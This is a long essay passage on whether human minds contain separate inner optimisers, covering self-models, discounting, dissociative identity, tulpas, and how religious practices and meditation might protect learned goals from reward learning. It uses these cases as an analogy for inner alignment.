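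Frankfurt called these second-order desires. He was most interested in the ones about which desire to act on. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand her patients, without wanting to take it. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to affect what he does.

This account of what makes someone a person doesn't require two optimisers. The same planner could look for a dealer one day and a clinic the next. If the addict would be happier without the drug, his second-order desire also favours the option with more reward over time.

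Byrnes offers a mechanism in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last part of his 2024 series on intuitive self-models. He describes motivation in terms of thoughts that the brain finds more or less attractive, some of which are about oneself. A woman lying in bed with a train to catch may be attracted both by the thought of herself getting up and by the thought of her soft pillow. She regards getting up as what she wants and her attraction to the pillow as an urge that is stopping her, although both are just attractive thoughts. Byrnes argues in an earlier part, *The Active Self*, that the inner agent who seems to do the wanting corresponds to nothing real in the brain.

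The distinction still affects what people do. Suppose a man who is trying to quit smoking wants a cigarette. He might ask a colleague for one before thinking about it. A more elaborate plan would be to drive to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke will weaken his resolve. To make that plan, he has to think about his resolve, which reminds him that he doesn't want to be a smoker, and the plan loses its appeal. Byrnes concludes that long, sophisticated planning almost always serves desires that people endorse.

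If Byrnes is right, self-models keep most impulses from making full use of a person's planning. One apparent exception is a procrastinator who wrote on LessWrong that they avoid trying techniques against procrastination for fear that the techniques might work. Avoiding them requires some understanding of their own mind, and it serves the habit they say they hate. Byrnes could answer that the person does want to procrastinate at such moments. That may be true, but his rule needs a way to measure what people endorse independently of what they end up planning.

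### Pride and approval

The smoker dislikes the thought of himself smoking. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) tries to explain where such feelings come from. He proposes an innate reward, Approval Reward, that makes people feel pleasure when friends or people they admire seem to feel good about them, and displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about them. *Social drives 1* lists Approval Reward as one of four social rewards, along with sympathy, schadenfreude and provocation.

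Byrnes argues that thinking about yourself is closely associated with how you look to someone else, so thoughts about yourself tend to be attractive when other people would admire what you are doing. He imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If this person's friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will think of walking as his real desire and of reading as an addiction. If his friends were studious, he would instead blame his restlessness for keeping him from reading.

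On Byrnes's account, pride is a reward people give themselves by imagining how they look to others. Nobody else has to be there, just as the hermit might get some reward from an imagined reader. Byrnes thinks a typical person may imagine an admirer 10,000 times a day without noticing, though that number is a guess. So a man who returns a lost wallet without telling anyone isn't necessarily giving up reward, because he may get a little each time he thinks of himself as honest.

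Some people seem proud of things that everyone around them despises. Byrnes replies that rebels take their standards from other people, such as film characters or historical figures, or from a culture that admires being unique. This explanation is often plausible, but a theorist could propose an imaginary admirer for almost anyone. He also accepts that thoughts about oneself can be attractive for reasons that aren't social.

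People who care little about approval could be a better test. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes suggests that one type of sociopath has very weak approval and sympathy rewards. He expects these people to care little about prestige, though they may still seek dominance because of a different drive. By the same reasoning, they should take little pride in their character. If some of them were proud of keeping promises that nobody else knew about, that pride would have to come from something other than these rewards.

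Some evidence suggests that approval reaches the brain's reward system. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned 19 people and found that parts of the striatum responded both to winning money and to learning that others thought well of them. This doesn't show that approval is innately rewarding. Byrnes thinks that cells in the hypothalamus distinguish friends from enemies, but he says that no one has found them yet.

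In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the view that people inherit mental mechanisms and motives specialised for social rules, and gives culture a larger role. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. They could do so whether people find approval rewarding innately or learn to. For example, a baby might learn to value smiles because they come before milk and cuddles.

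How pride fits into Scholl's question depends on which account is right. If approval is an innate reward, someone who gives up comfort for pride is exchanging one reward for another, much like the marathon runner. If people learn to value approval, then a woman who keeps a promise to her dead husband for thirty years, sacrificing a great deal and getting no comfort from it, is still pursuing a goal after its reward has ended. Byrnes's account is probably right about many everyday cases, but nobody has shown that it covers all of them.

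### Bargaining with a future self

A self-model also lets people predict what they will do later. Ainslie has made this the basis of a theory of willpower. He starts from evidence that people and animals discount future rewards along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens out:

value now = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, and k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose a woman with a k of 1 values an evening's drinking at 5 and a clear head the next morning at 8.

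| Choice | Value of drinking | Value of a clear head |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight only | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| One night, a week from now | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| The next seven nights together | 13.0 | 13.7 |

She wants to stay sober next week but not tonight. When next week comes, she will again want to drink that night, and she will. The discount factor γ in the prediction-error formula wouldn't cause this reversal, because it reduces the values of drinking and staying sober by the same proportion for each extra day of waiting.

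The last row gives Ainslie's solution. If she sees tonight's decision as a choice about all seven nights, she prefers to stay sober. Her present and future selves are like neighbours in a drought who each want to water their gardens but would all be worse off if everyone did. She keeps the bargain with her future selves tonight because drinking would make her expect to drink tomorrow too.

Experiments support part of this. In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were more willing to wait for a larger reward when they chose for five occasions at once. In 2003, Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats also waited more often when one choice settled a series of three rewards. Rats presumably have no elaborate self-model, so adding up rewards doesn't require one. But the experimenters tied the choices together, whereas the woman can change her mind every evening, so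 tonight's choice affects the others mainly through what she learns about herself from it.

In this example, her self-model brings her closer to what reward favours over time. But Ainslie also thinks personal rules can become rigid. Ten years later, she might refuse a glass of champagne at her daughter's wedding because she fears that one exception would undo the rule, even though she would enjoy the glass and wouldn't drink again that month. If her fear is mistaken, following the rule now gives her less reward than breaking it would. She would have a divergent goal only if she knew the exception was harmless and still refused.

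None of this requires her to act against her strongest desire. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* uses computational models and evidence from neuroscience to argue that nobody can overcome their strongest desire at the moment they have it. Bundling the nights together avoids the problem by changing which desire is strongest. In Byrnes's similar account of willpower, the woman in bed holds the thought of herself getting up so firmly in mind that the pillow can't distract her. He suggests that she sometimes fails because controlling attention is innately unpleasant. He argues that there is an evolutionary reason for this, since random thoughts are sometimes useful, but he knows of no experiment that has looked for a signal of this unpleasantness in the brain.

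### Characters that stabilise themselves

If people act on what they expect of themselves, their characters could become more stable over time. Adam Safron and colleagues propose a version of this idea in *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), based on active inference, a theory in which brains predict what will happen and act to make some of those predictions come true. An agent that models itself and the world could settle into what they call "value cores", states that it keeps returning to in imagination and in action. They suggest that inner optimisers of this sort might help make AI systems safe, because goals that fit a model of oneself and others could be steady and shared.

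As a toy example, suppose a boy has shared his sweets on six of ten occasions, so he expects himself to share. If he always does whatever he has done more often, he will share on the next ten occasions too, and his record will rise from 60 to 80 per cent. Under the same rule, a boy who shared on four of his first ten occasions will never share again, and after ten more his record will have fallen to 20 per cent. A difference of two acts of sharing has become a stable difference in character.

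So a self-model could make cruelty as stable as kindness. Safron and colleagues argue that intelligence and values are entangled in agents like these, which would make it harder for a highly intelligent agent to have values incompatible with human ones. The toy example doesn't support this, since nothing in it favours the generous boy.

The paper has "simulating" in its title, but its abstract reports no simulation results. According to the abstract, the paper describes how value cores could form, so the claim that they would agree with other people's values is still only an argument. The connection to dopamine is also conjecture. Active inference usually treats goals as a kind of prediction, and nobody has shown that dopamine trains a person's self-model to form value cores.

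### Whether self-models control anything

A self-model may only describe what the rest of the brain has already decided. *Whodunnit?* argues that intentions and actions arise together in systems that predict their own outcomes. When one of these predictions becomes conscious, a "self system" mistakes it for a command. The person would then be like a child in a car who turns a toy steering wheel just before every bend and believes she is driving.

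People sometimes get their own reasons wrong. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

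But people's false beliefs about their own taste can change what they choose later. In a later version of the experiment, published in 2014, participants chose between the same faces again. They were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the experimenters had tricked them into thinking they had chosen it.

Attempts to change behaviour by appealing to people's identity have had mixed results. In 2011, Christopher Bryan and colleagues surveyed 214 registered voters in New Jersey before an election. One group answered questions about "being a voter" and the other answered questions about "voting". Turnout was 90 per cent in the first group and 79 per cent in the second. In 2016, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested the same wording in a much larger experiment and found no such effect.

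Byrnes thinks self-models matter less for motivation than most people assume. He points out that some people feel, after long meditation, that they no longer make decisions, yet they still write books and pursue tenure. He thinks a self-model influences behaviour by making one thought bring another to mind. For example, the thought of a cigarette reminds a smoker that he is trying to quit, and that thought is unpleasant. His view fits the evidence fairly well. A self-model can change a close decision, as it seems to have done with the faces, without being the source of most of a person's goals.

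### One mind described as several

Many people describe inner conflict as an argument between parts of themselves. Kaj Sotala developed this idea in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of essays he began in 2019. He combined a theory of consciousness, in which many brain processes compete for access to a shared workspace, with Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a family of parts.

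One of his essays builds up to this picture from a design for a robot that has to avoid disasters. The robot remembers what happened before each disaster. Some of its processes try to prevent similar situations, and others take emergency action when one arises anyway. In a person, these processes could look like agents. Suppose a man's classmates once laughed at him for giving a wrong answer. As an adult, he prepares obsessively for meetings, and if someone asks him a question he can't answer, he makes a joke and changes the subject. He may feel that one part of him is a slave-driver and another is a clown.

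This could describe what therapy patients experience well without showing that they contain several inner optimisers. A list of dangerous situations, each paired with a reaction, would produce the joke. To count as an optimiser, the joking part would have to compare options and find a new way to avoid embarrassment if jokes stopped working. The man can do that, but perhaps only by using the same planner that prepares him for meetings, in which case his parts might be several goals that share one planner.

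### Dissociative identity disorder

The most extreme descriptions of a divided mind are of people with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. These people have two or more identities, often called alters, and gaps in memory that may include what another alter did. In 2006, Jeffrey Johnson and colleagues estimated from interviews with 658 adults in New York State that 1.5 per cent had the disorder in a given year.

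Researchers disagree about what causes dissociative identity disorder. In one model, the mind divides in response to severe childhood trauma, while in the other, people learn the role from therapists, films and the rest of their culture. Steven Lynn and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the number of alters per patient rose dramatically from the 1970s to the 1990s, and that patients in India typically switch after sleeping, as characters with the disorder do in Indian media. Phelps argues that the diagnosis is a label for certain changes in behaviour, especially in speech, and that other people's reactions probably reinforce them.

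Byrnes thinks the experience is real and comes from the self-model. Everyone is somewhat different when angry, sad or frightened. If these emotions are strong enough, he suggests, it may be easier for the brain to represent several people than one person in several moods. Culture makes that model more likely, but this doesn't mean the patient is lying. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* calls his series enlightening but describes him as an amateur neuroscientist, and he says himself that he is not an expert on the disorder. Tolchinsky, Levin and colleagues (2025) start their theory of dissociative disorders from the idea that a self exists only over time, not at a single moment.

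Memory experiments can test how separate the alters are. If two alters were independent optimisers, each should be unable to use what only the other had learned. In 2006, Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues gave patients in one identity a multiple-choice test on material they had learned in another. The patients scored worse than chance. Guessing would have given them a score near chance, so they must have had some information about which answers were right.

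One explanation is that the patients were faking. Byrnes tentatively suggests another. Remembering "I saw the dog" would require bringing back the identity that saw it, and that identity conflicts with the present one, much as humming one tune makes it hard to recall another. The conflict might feel like a sign that "dog" is the wrong answer.

Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally (2012) used reaction times, which are harder to fake. They tested 11 patients in an identity that claimed not to remember certain details from another identity's life. The patients were slower to respond to words for those details, as people are when they recognise something. The information was available to that identity even though the patients were apparently unaware of it.

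Other studies found larger differences between identities. Simone Reinders and colleagues (2012) compared 11 patients with 18 people who had learned to act out two identities. When both groups listened to descriptions of traumatic memories, the patients' heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity changed between identities in ways that the actors failed to reproduce. Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as blind years earlier. During therapy, some of her identities began to see. Electrodes on her scalp picked up a normal brain response to a changing pattern when she was in a sighted identity, but not when she was in a blind one.

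These findings are difficult to explain if patients are only telling stories about themselves, but they don't require several optimisers. Anyone's heart races when they are frightened and slows when they are calm, and people can weaken the brain's response to a pattern by letting their eyes go out of focus. The simplest account that fits both kinds of evidence is one learner whose emotions, attention and access to memories change greatly with its current self-model. These changes can still cause practical problems, such as when a man promises in one identity to collect his son from school and doesn't know in another that the boy is waiting.

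### Tulpas

Some people deliberately create a second self called a tulpa, an imagined companion that they experience as having a mind of its own. They usually spend weeks or months talking to it and imagining its looks and character, until it seems to answer without their help. The experience may resemble how some religious believers come to hear God.

The anthropologist Samuel Veissière surveyed 118 of these people and found that nearly all considered their tulpa a person. Only 8.5 per cent explained it metaphysically, while about 76.5 per cent thought the explanation was psychological or neurological. Making a tulpa had improved their condition, said 93.7 per cent. The respondents came from online communities devoted to the practice, so people who had tried it and regretted it were probably less likely to answer.

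The survey suggests that a mind can contain more than one apparent agent without serious conflict, at least among people who keep up the practice. It doesn't show whether a tulpa has goals of its own. Novelists often report that their characters surprise them, and a tulpa might be a character that someone has imagined so often that it becomes effortless. If a woman's tulpa urges her to phone her mother, the advice could come from her own planning system.

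### What would show separate optimisers

A stronger test would give two apparent agents different goals and see whether each could pursue its own. Suppose a woman has alters called Anna and Beth. An experimenter teaches Anna that a puzzle box contains a voucher for her favourite restaurant. Later, he tells only Beth that the restaurant has closed. If Anna loses interest in the box without knowing why, she and Beth share at least some of the values that guide their choices. If Anna keeps trying to open it, and finds a new method when the experimenter jams the lid, her planning uses information separate from Beth's.

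Even this would not be enough, because one planner could do the same with two sets of memories. Evidence that both agents can plan at the same time would be stronger. For example, a tulpa could work on a long sum while its maker plays a difficult game of chess. If neither did worse than when working alone, it would be hard to argue that they were taking turns using a single planner. Researchers would still have to rule out ordinary skill at multitasking, perhaps by comparing the pair with people who had practised both tasks for as long.

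Separate planners might still learn from the same rewards. Anna and Beth have one stomach and one set of dopamine neurons, so a good meal would be rewarding whichever of them ate it. Nobody knows whether their brain could learn to value that meal differently for each of them, and the idea that dopamine trains each alter separately is conjecture. The memory tests, the brain scans and the tulpa survey didn't measure dopamine.

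## How religious practices might protect or correct learned goals

In the 2020 discussion, Demski suggested that surroundings that remove temptation and encourage restraint could help a learned goal survive the brain's reward learning. A woman who decides to stay sober for a week has to keep to that decision every evening, which would be easier where nobody sold alcohol and her neighbours thought well of people who didn't drink. Monasteries and strict sects have worked this way for centuries.

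Religious groups often keep their members well away from particular temptations. Dopamine mostly strengthens what people do, so members who never give in don't get the reward that would reinforce doing so. The group can also add modest rewards for approved conduct, so that the reward system reinforces behaviour it might otherwise have undermined. Demski thought this was easier in a community, but that a person could also do it alone.

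### An option that nobody tries

Suppose a young man grows up in a village where the church forbids dancing. Every Saturday, he can go to hymn practice or to a dance hall. Dancing would bring him a reward of 1, but after years of sermons he values it at only 0.2. Hymn practice brings 0.4, and he values it at 0.3. He always chooses the option he values more, and his learning rate is 0.1.

Over the next few months of Saturdays, the value of hymn practice settles at 0.4. The value of dancing stays at 0.2 because he never tries it, like the father who turned down the experience machine. He could sing hymns for the rest of his life without finding out what he had missed by not dancing.

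Now suppose that, after some months, a cousin talks him into going dancing.

| | Value of hymn practice | Value of dancing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 30 Saturdays of hymns | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After one visit to the dance hall | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| After two visits | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| After three visits | 0.40 | 0.42 |

One lapse is not enough to change his preference, but three are. With a faster learning rate of 0.3, a single visit would raise the value of dancing to 0.44, and he would want to go back the following week.

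Curiosity has the same effect more slowly. If he crosses the river on one Saturday in twenty, he will make his third visit after about 60 Saturdays on average. A rule against crossing the river would protect his preference better than a rule against dancing, because he would never get close enough to hear the band.

Rewards for good conduct work differently from the barrier, which preserves a mistaken estimate. If cake and praise raise the reward from hymn practice to 0.7, he needs ten visits to the dance hall before he prefers it. If they raise it above 1, no number of visits will change his mind, but the mistake is then harmless because he no longer gives up reward by staying in the village.

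Demski also described an ascetic, who gives up ordinary pleasures for religious reasons and whose fellow ascetics reward him for resisting them. Giving in then feels bad. If shame takes 0.7 from the young man's pleasure in dancing, an evening at the dance hall is worth only 0.3, and even a hundred visits won't make him prefer it. He might be happier if he moved to the city, where nobody would shame him, but he would first have to lose his family and friends. Demski called this a local maximum, meaning that every small change makes things worse even though a large one might make them better.

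One weakness of the barrier is that it keeps high estimates from changing as well as low ones. A man who danced every week for ten years before joining the church values dancing at nearly 1, and staying on his side of the river gives him no experience that would lower that value. Saint Jerome, who lived as a hermit in the Syrian desert in the fourth century, wrote that he had only scorpions and wild beasts for company, yet often imagined himself among dancing girls. Avoidance should therefore protect people who grew up with a rule better than it protects converts.

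The example also assumes that dancing is the better choice. Suppose the building across the river is a casino. The excitement comes at once and the debts come months later, so his brain may attribute the excitement to the casino and the debts to something else. Staying away would then bring him more reward over time. Many believers defend their rules on these grounds, and for gambling or heroin they have a good case.

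### Vows, fasting, seclusion and confession

*Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* (Luhrmann and Morgain, 2012) describes research by two other anthropologists on how believers seclude themselves from temptation. Saba Mahmood studied pious Muslims in Egypt who avoid seeing, hearing or speaking about things that weaken faith. Rebecca Lester studied young women in their first year at a Mexican convent. Those who came to feel that they had chosen rightly felt that they belonged among the sisters before they came to experience their bodies as complete within the convent walls, and they took up intense self-scrutiny later still. If Lester has the order of these stages right, the women already found the sisters' company rewarding when they took on some of the convent's harder disciplines.

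A vow changes the consequences of a choice without changing the person's surroundings. If the young man swears not to dance and then visits the hall out of curiosity, he loses self-respect and perhaps his standing in the church. The vow also leads him to treat many Saturdays as a single decision, as in Ainslie's account of willpower.

Fasting may correct a person's estimate of how unpleasant it is to go without food and water, rather than hide the reward of having them. A Muslim who fasts from dawn to sunset during Ramadan still knows how good dinner will be, and hunger makes it better. A girl who dreads her first full day might find that the hunger comes and goes, and that her family praises her and eats with her at sunset, and so come to value fasting more.

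Confession deals with lapses that have already happened. If the young man has to tell his pastor about the dance, dreading the conversation will spoil some of his evening. Once he has confessed, he can treat the lapse as over and return to his vow instead of abandoning it. But confession could also encourage lapses if it is only mildly unpleasant. If dancing brings a reward of 1 and confessing takes away only 0.2, he does better by dancing every Saturday and confessing every Sunday than by going to hymn practice.

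These are inferences from the learning rule, and the anthropologists did not measure reward. Researchers could test them by asking people, before they take a vow and again years later, how much they expect to enjoy a temptation. If vows and seclusion protect learned goals, the expectations of people who have never tried the temptation should hardly change.

### Costly rules and the survival of communes

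Strict rules can hold a group together. According to costly signalling theory, taking part in a demanding ritual shows that a person is committed, because someone who only wanted to live off the others' work would not think it worth the trouble.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this theory on 83 American communes from the nineteenth century. Communes make a good test because they fail if members stop working for one another. The researchers counted the rituals and restrictions each commune imposed, such as bans on alcohol or meat. Religious communes with more of these requirements tended to last longer. In secular communes the requirements made no clear difference, so sacrifice alone doesn't seem to have been enough to keep a commune together.

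Later evidence is less favourable to religion. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they accounted for other factors. A commune's population, age and land ownership all mattered. They note that earlier studies had typically compared religion and survival without such controls. Religion might still have an indirect effect, by helping a commune to grow or to buy land. The result also concerns religion in general, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding about costly rules.

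Neither study shows that rules protect anyone's goals. If the young man's village banned music as well as dancing, the people who most enjoyed music might leave, and the remaining villagers would look more devoted even if nobody had changed. Researchers would have to follow individual members, including those who left, to tell whether the rules affected people's goals or only who stayed.

The theory also has to explain rituals that nobody else sees, since these send no signal. *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* (Sosis, 2003) proposes a model of how people manage to bear the short-term burdens of ritual and suggests why groups may require private rituals. A private ritual may change the person who performs it. A woman who prays alone every morning may come to find prayer less of a burden, and public rituals then become easier for her too.

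Costly acts may also affect the people watching. Henrich explains the link between costly displays and deep commitment through cultural learning. A boy who sees his grandmother go hungry for her faith has reason to think she means what she says about it. He may then adopt her low opinion of the dance hall without ever going there, so the mistaken estimate in the example could pass from one generation to the next.

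### Whether prayer is rewarding

If religious practices are themselves rewarding, believers need less protection from other rewards. In *Rewarding prayers*, Schjødt, Stødkilde-Jørgensen and colleagues (2008) scanned Danish Christians and found more activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the upper striatum, during silent prayer than during comparable non-religious recitals. According to the meta-analysis *Neural correlates of religious behavior related to Christianity* (2025), activity in this experiment rose during both the Lord's Prayer and personal prayer, and fell when participants recited a rhyme or made wishes to Santa Claus.

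Schjødt and colleagues took this as support for the idea that habitual prayer can stimulate the dopamine system. But the caudate also contributes to language, movement and many other functions. *The neural basis of religious cognition* describes another study in which the caudate was among the regions that responded to certainty in a belief, whether or not the belief had evidence. The Danish Christians were presumably more certain of God than of Santa Claus, so certainty could explain some of the difference.

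Ferguson, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Reward, salience, and attentional networks are activated by religious experience*, looked for a more specific signal in 19 devout Mormons, for whom "feeling the Spirit" is a familiar experience of peace and warmth. In one task, participants read short religious quotations and rated how strongly they felt the Spirit. All the quotations came from C. S. Lewis, but the researchers randomly attributed them to Mormon leaders or to other figures such as Pope Francis. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher when participants felt the Spirit more strongly, but it did not significantly correlate with their ratings of how meaningful the words were.

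The participants also watched church videos and pressed a button when their feelings were strongest. After allowing for the delay in blood flow, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that activity in the nucleus accumbens peaked one to three seconds before each press. They suggest that pairing religious ideas with this response could make the ideas rewarding in themselves.

The researchers chose the participants from 44 volunteers, all former missionaries, partly because they went to church every week and reported spiritual feelings in daily life. The results therefore show what can happen in very devout people, not what usually happens in church. Ferguson and colleagues also accept that some participants may have exaggerated their feelings to please the researchers, and that the brain activity could have come after participants decided they had felt the Spirit.

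Ten years later, the review *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices* (2026) cites the same study of 19 Mormons when it links religious experience to reward circuits. Small samples are common in this field. In two of the experiments covered by *The convergent neuroscience of Christian prayer and attachment relationships* (2025), researchers scanned six Christians as they recited a psalm. It is reasonable to think prayer is rewarding for some believers, but the scans are weak evidence about how many find it rewarding, or how rewarding it is.

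### Learning to sense God's presence

Prayer might become more rewarding with practice, especially if the person praying comes to feel that someone is listening. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann spent years among evangelical Christians in the United States who talk to God informally, for example by imagining having coffee with him. In Big Questions Online's *What Happens When We Pray?*, she describes newcomers who said at first that God didn't talk to them. After some months, a few reported recognising his voice as they would their mother's on the phone.

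Luhrmann ran an experiment to test whether people were simply learning what to say in church. She and her colleagues recruited 104 people, mostly from four congregations near San Francisco, and randomly assigned 56 to imaginative prayer and 48 to lectures on the Gospels. Both groups listened to half-hour recordings. The prayer group heard instructions to imagine scenes from the Bible with all their senses. In one scene, they were to follow a shepherd over a hill, smell the grass and stop to talk to him.

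After a month, the prayer group reported sharper mental images, more unusual sensory experiences and a more vivid experience of God. They also did better than the lecture group at spotting letters that flashed by and at a task that required mental images. These results make it less likely that the prayer group had only learned to describe their experiences differently. But the tasks test attention and imagery, so they can't show whether God felt more real.

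Most participants already shared the churches' expectations about prayer, and they had answered an advertisement for people interested in spiritual transformation. An atheist who spent a month with the same recordings might only get better at imagining the scenes they describe. In 2021, Luhrmann and colleagues reported on more than 2,000 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Those who readily became absorbed in their inner experience, and those who thought of the mind as open to outside influence, were more likely to report sensing gods or spirits. These findings were correlational and did not test the effect of prayer.

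If practice can make an unseen companion feel present, it could bring social rewards to someone who lives alone. A nun in her cell may feel God's approval each time she resists going back to sleep before morning prayers. In Byrnes's terms, she would be getting approval reward from a listener who always seems present. This could help explain how people sustain solitary asceticism, but none of these experiments measured reward, so the link is still a guess.

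### Meditation and the size of prediction errors

Some practices aim to weaken the influence of rewards in general. Many Buddhists believe that craving causes suffering, and that a person can learn through meditation to notice a pleasant sensation come and go without grasping at it. If they are right, meditation might change how the brain responds to rewards.

Kirk and Montague (2015), in *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task*, compared 28 experienced meditators, mostly from a Zen centre, with 30 people who did not meditate. In a scanner, everyone saw a yellow light, followed six seconds later by a squirt of fruit juice. Once they had learned to expect the juice, it sometimes arrived four seconds late. In the non-meditators, the putamen, part of the striatum, responded both when the juice failed to come and when it came unexpectedly. In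 the meditators, the researchers found no such responses at their usual statistical threshold. The difference between the groups was modest, and reached significance only after the researchers limited the search to a region chosen in advance.

The groups responded alike to the juice in the first part of the experiment, so the meditators weren't simply indifferent to it. But people who take up Zen may have been different from the start. Kirk, Pagnoni and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain*, therefore randomly assigned beginners to eight weeks of mindfulness training or to another course. In the juice task, the 17 people trained in mindfulness showed a weaker response in the putamen to unexpected juice than the 18 who took the other course. A third group, who had no training and were only told once to attend to their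 breathing, had prediction errors that looked normal.

A second experiment used money and different participants. The researchers scanned them before and after training, and again found weaker positive prediction errors only in those who had learned mindfulness. Neither experiment found a reliable difference for negative errors. In the juice experiment, another region, the posterior insula, which tracks sensations from the body, responded more strongly to juice in the mindfulness group whether or not it came on time. That fits the Buddhist account quite well, because the juice still registered, perhaps more than before, but whether it was expected mattered less.

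Weaker errors could slow learning. If meditation halved the effect of each error on the young man, he would need six visits to the dance hall instead of three to start preferring it. He would also be slower to give up a goal that had stopped rewarding him, so meditation would protect bad goals along with good ones.

However, the evidence doesn't show that meditators learn more slowly. In the juice experiment, all three groups learned what the light meant. In *Brief mindfulness-based meditation enhances the speed of learning following positive prediction errors* (2024), people who had just meditated learned faster from better-than-expected results than people who had done a puzzle, and were more inclined to try different options. Someone with those tendencies would be more likely to cross the river and would need fewer visits to change his mind. Years of meditation may not have the same effect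 as a few minutes, but if they do, they could weaken the protection a monastery gets from leaving temptations untested.

Prayer can also reduce pain. Elmholdt, Skewes and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced Pain Sensation and Reduced BOLD Signal in Parietofrontal Networks*, gave 28 devout Protestants painful electric shocks while they said either a religious prayer or a secular one. According to the 2026 review, the religious prayer reduced the pain's intensity by 11 per cent and its unpleasantness by 26 per cent. The effect didn't seem to depend on the brain's own opioids. If an ascetic can make pain less unpleasant, kneeling for hours on a stone floor is less of a sacrifice than an observer would assume.

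### Do believers give up reward at all?

Religion may not need to protect goals from reward if it works mostly through innately satisfying rewards. In that case, a churchgoer who gives up her Sunday mornings gets friends, music and the good opinion of people she admires, so reward still supports her goals.

In *Highly religious participants recruit areas of social cognition in personal prayer* (2009), Schjødt and his colleagues found that personal prayer engaged brain regions that people use to think about other minds. They argue that talking to God is like an ordinary conversation for people who consider him real. In 2003, Richard Sosis and Bradley Ruffle had members of Israeli kibbutzim play a game in which taking less money left more for both players. On religious kibbutzim, the men, whose duties include communal prayer, took less than the women. This suggests that praying together strengthens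 social ties, although the men and women also differed in other ways.

Before baptism, some young Amish people try cars, phones and parties, yet by most estimates more than four-fifths eventually join the church. If their loyalty depended only on never having tried these things, we would expect more of them to leave. They may stay because they find life among their families more rewarding, or because they dread losing those families. In either case, social reward seems to matter more than ignorance of the alternatives.

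Religious practices may also have benefits that aren't social. Patrick McNamara, in *The Motivational Origins of Religious Practices*, proposed that they activate the frontal lobes, which he thought was rewarding in itself and helped people control their impulses. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this directly. Evidence on patience is mixed. *A review of the neuroscience of religion* (2025) reports that more religious adolescents and young adults were more willing to wait for larger rewards, but another study found the opposite in older people.

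Social reward probably explains much of ordinary religious life, so communal worship and shared fasts are better described as redirecting reward towards approved goals than as shielding goals from reward. The same may be true of imaginative prayer. Seclusion and rules that keep people well away from a temptation are most likely to shield goals, especially for people who grew up with these practices. Vows and confession could shield goals by keeping a person from trying something, or redirect reward by changing how it feels afterwards. Meditation is the best candidate for weakening the pull of reward, though the evidence so far is limited to rewards of juice and small sums of money. Templeton World Charity Foundation describes a randomised trial of the Jesus Prayer, in which people repeat a short appeal in time with their breathing and try to still their thoughts. The trial could help show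 whether repetitive prayer has similar effects.

Many believers would object that this misdescribes what they do. They pray because they think they owe it to God or because they love him, and they don't expect to enjoy it every time. A Baptist News Global article on the Mormon scans makes the same point, that people commonly pray and worship without feeling anything pleasant, and it mentions Mother Teresa. Her letters, published in 2007, describe almost fifty years in which she felt that God was absent. She still had other rewards, including the company of her sisters and the admiration of much of the world. But she kept getting up before dawn to pray even though, for most of that time, she no longer felt the closeness to God that had drawn her to the work.

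## Why severe divergence might be rare

Most people's learned goals have to survive ordinary temptations and disappointments without the protection of a monastery. If reward learning often produced planners with goals of their own, some should ruin the people who have them. Yet deaths that clearly result from such a goal are rare, although less obvious failures could be common and pass for normal life. Scholl wanted to know how evolution had kept such deaths rare. He could imagine minds in which a sufficiently powerful inner optimiser was always fatal.

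Severe divergence might be rare because reward corrects bad goals quickly, or because the planner cannot escape reward. Pain might also stop the planner from doing much damage. Evolution might have removed the worst designs long ago, and other people might restrain anyone who still goes to extremes.

### Correction within days

Kaj Sotala thought reward would usually correct a bad goal before it did much harm. In DeepMind's simulations, the inner learner developed because it was good at earning reward, so he expected it to start with roughly the right goal. If circumstances changed, further reward would reshape the inner learner, provided nobody had frozen the network's connections. He thought serious mismatches were more likely when the outer process is far slower than the inner one, as with evolution. He took the DeepMind work to suggest that even the brain's slower process takes days rather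 than years.

Suppose a cook scrubs pans until midnight because her first head chef always praised her for it. Her new one never notices, and she would rather be at home. If each disappointment removes a fraction α of her eagerness, and she gives up correspondingly less of her evening the next time, her total loss is

c + c(1 − α) + c(1 − α)² + … = c / α

where c is the cost of the first late night. If α is 0.1, the mistake costs her the equivalent of ten full late nights. Even if α is 0.01, it costs her only a hundred.

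The result is much worse if the disappointments are far apart. A man who spends every evening growing giant marrows for the village show finds out only once a year what the judges think. If each defeat removes a tenth of his remaining enthusiasm, he loses ten years' worth of evenings in total. If it removes a hundredth, he loses about 45 years' worth over the next 60. Boredom won't stop him, because he already expects the evenings to be dull and thinks the prize will be worth it.

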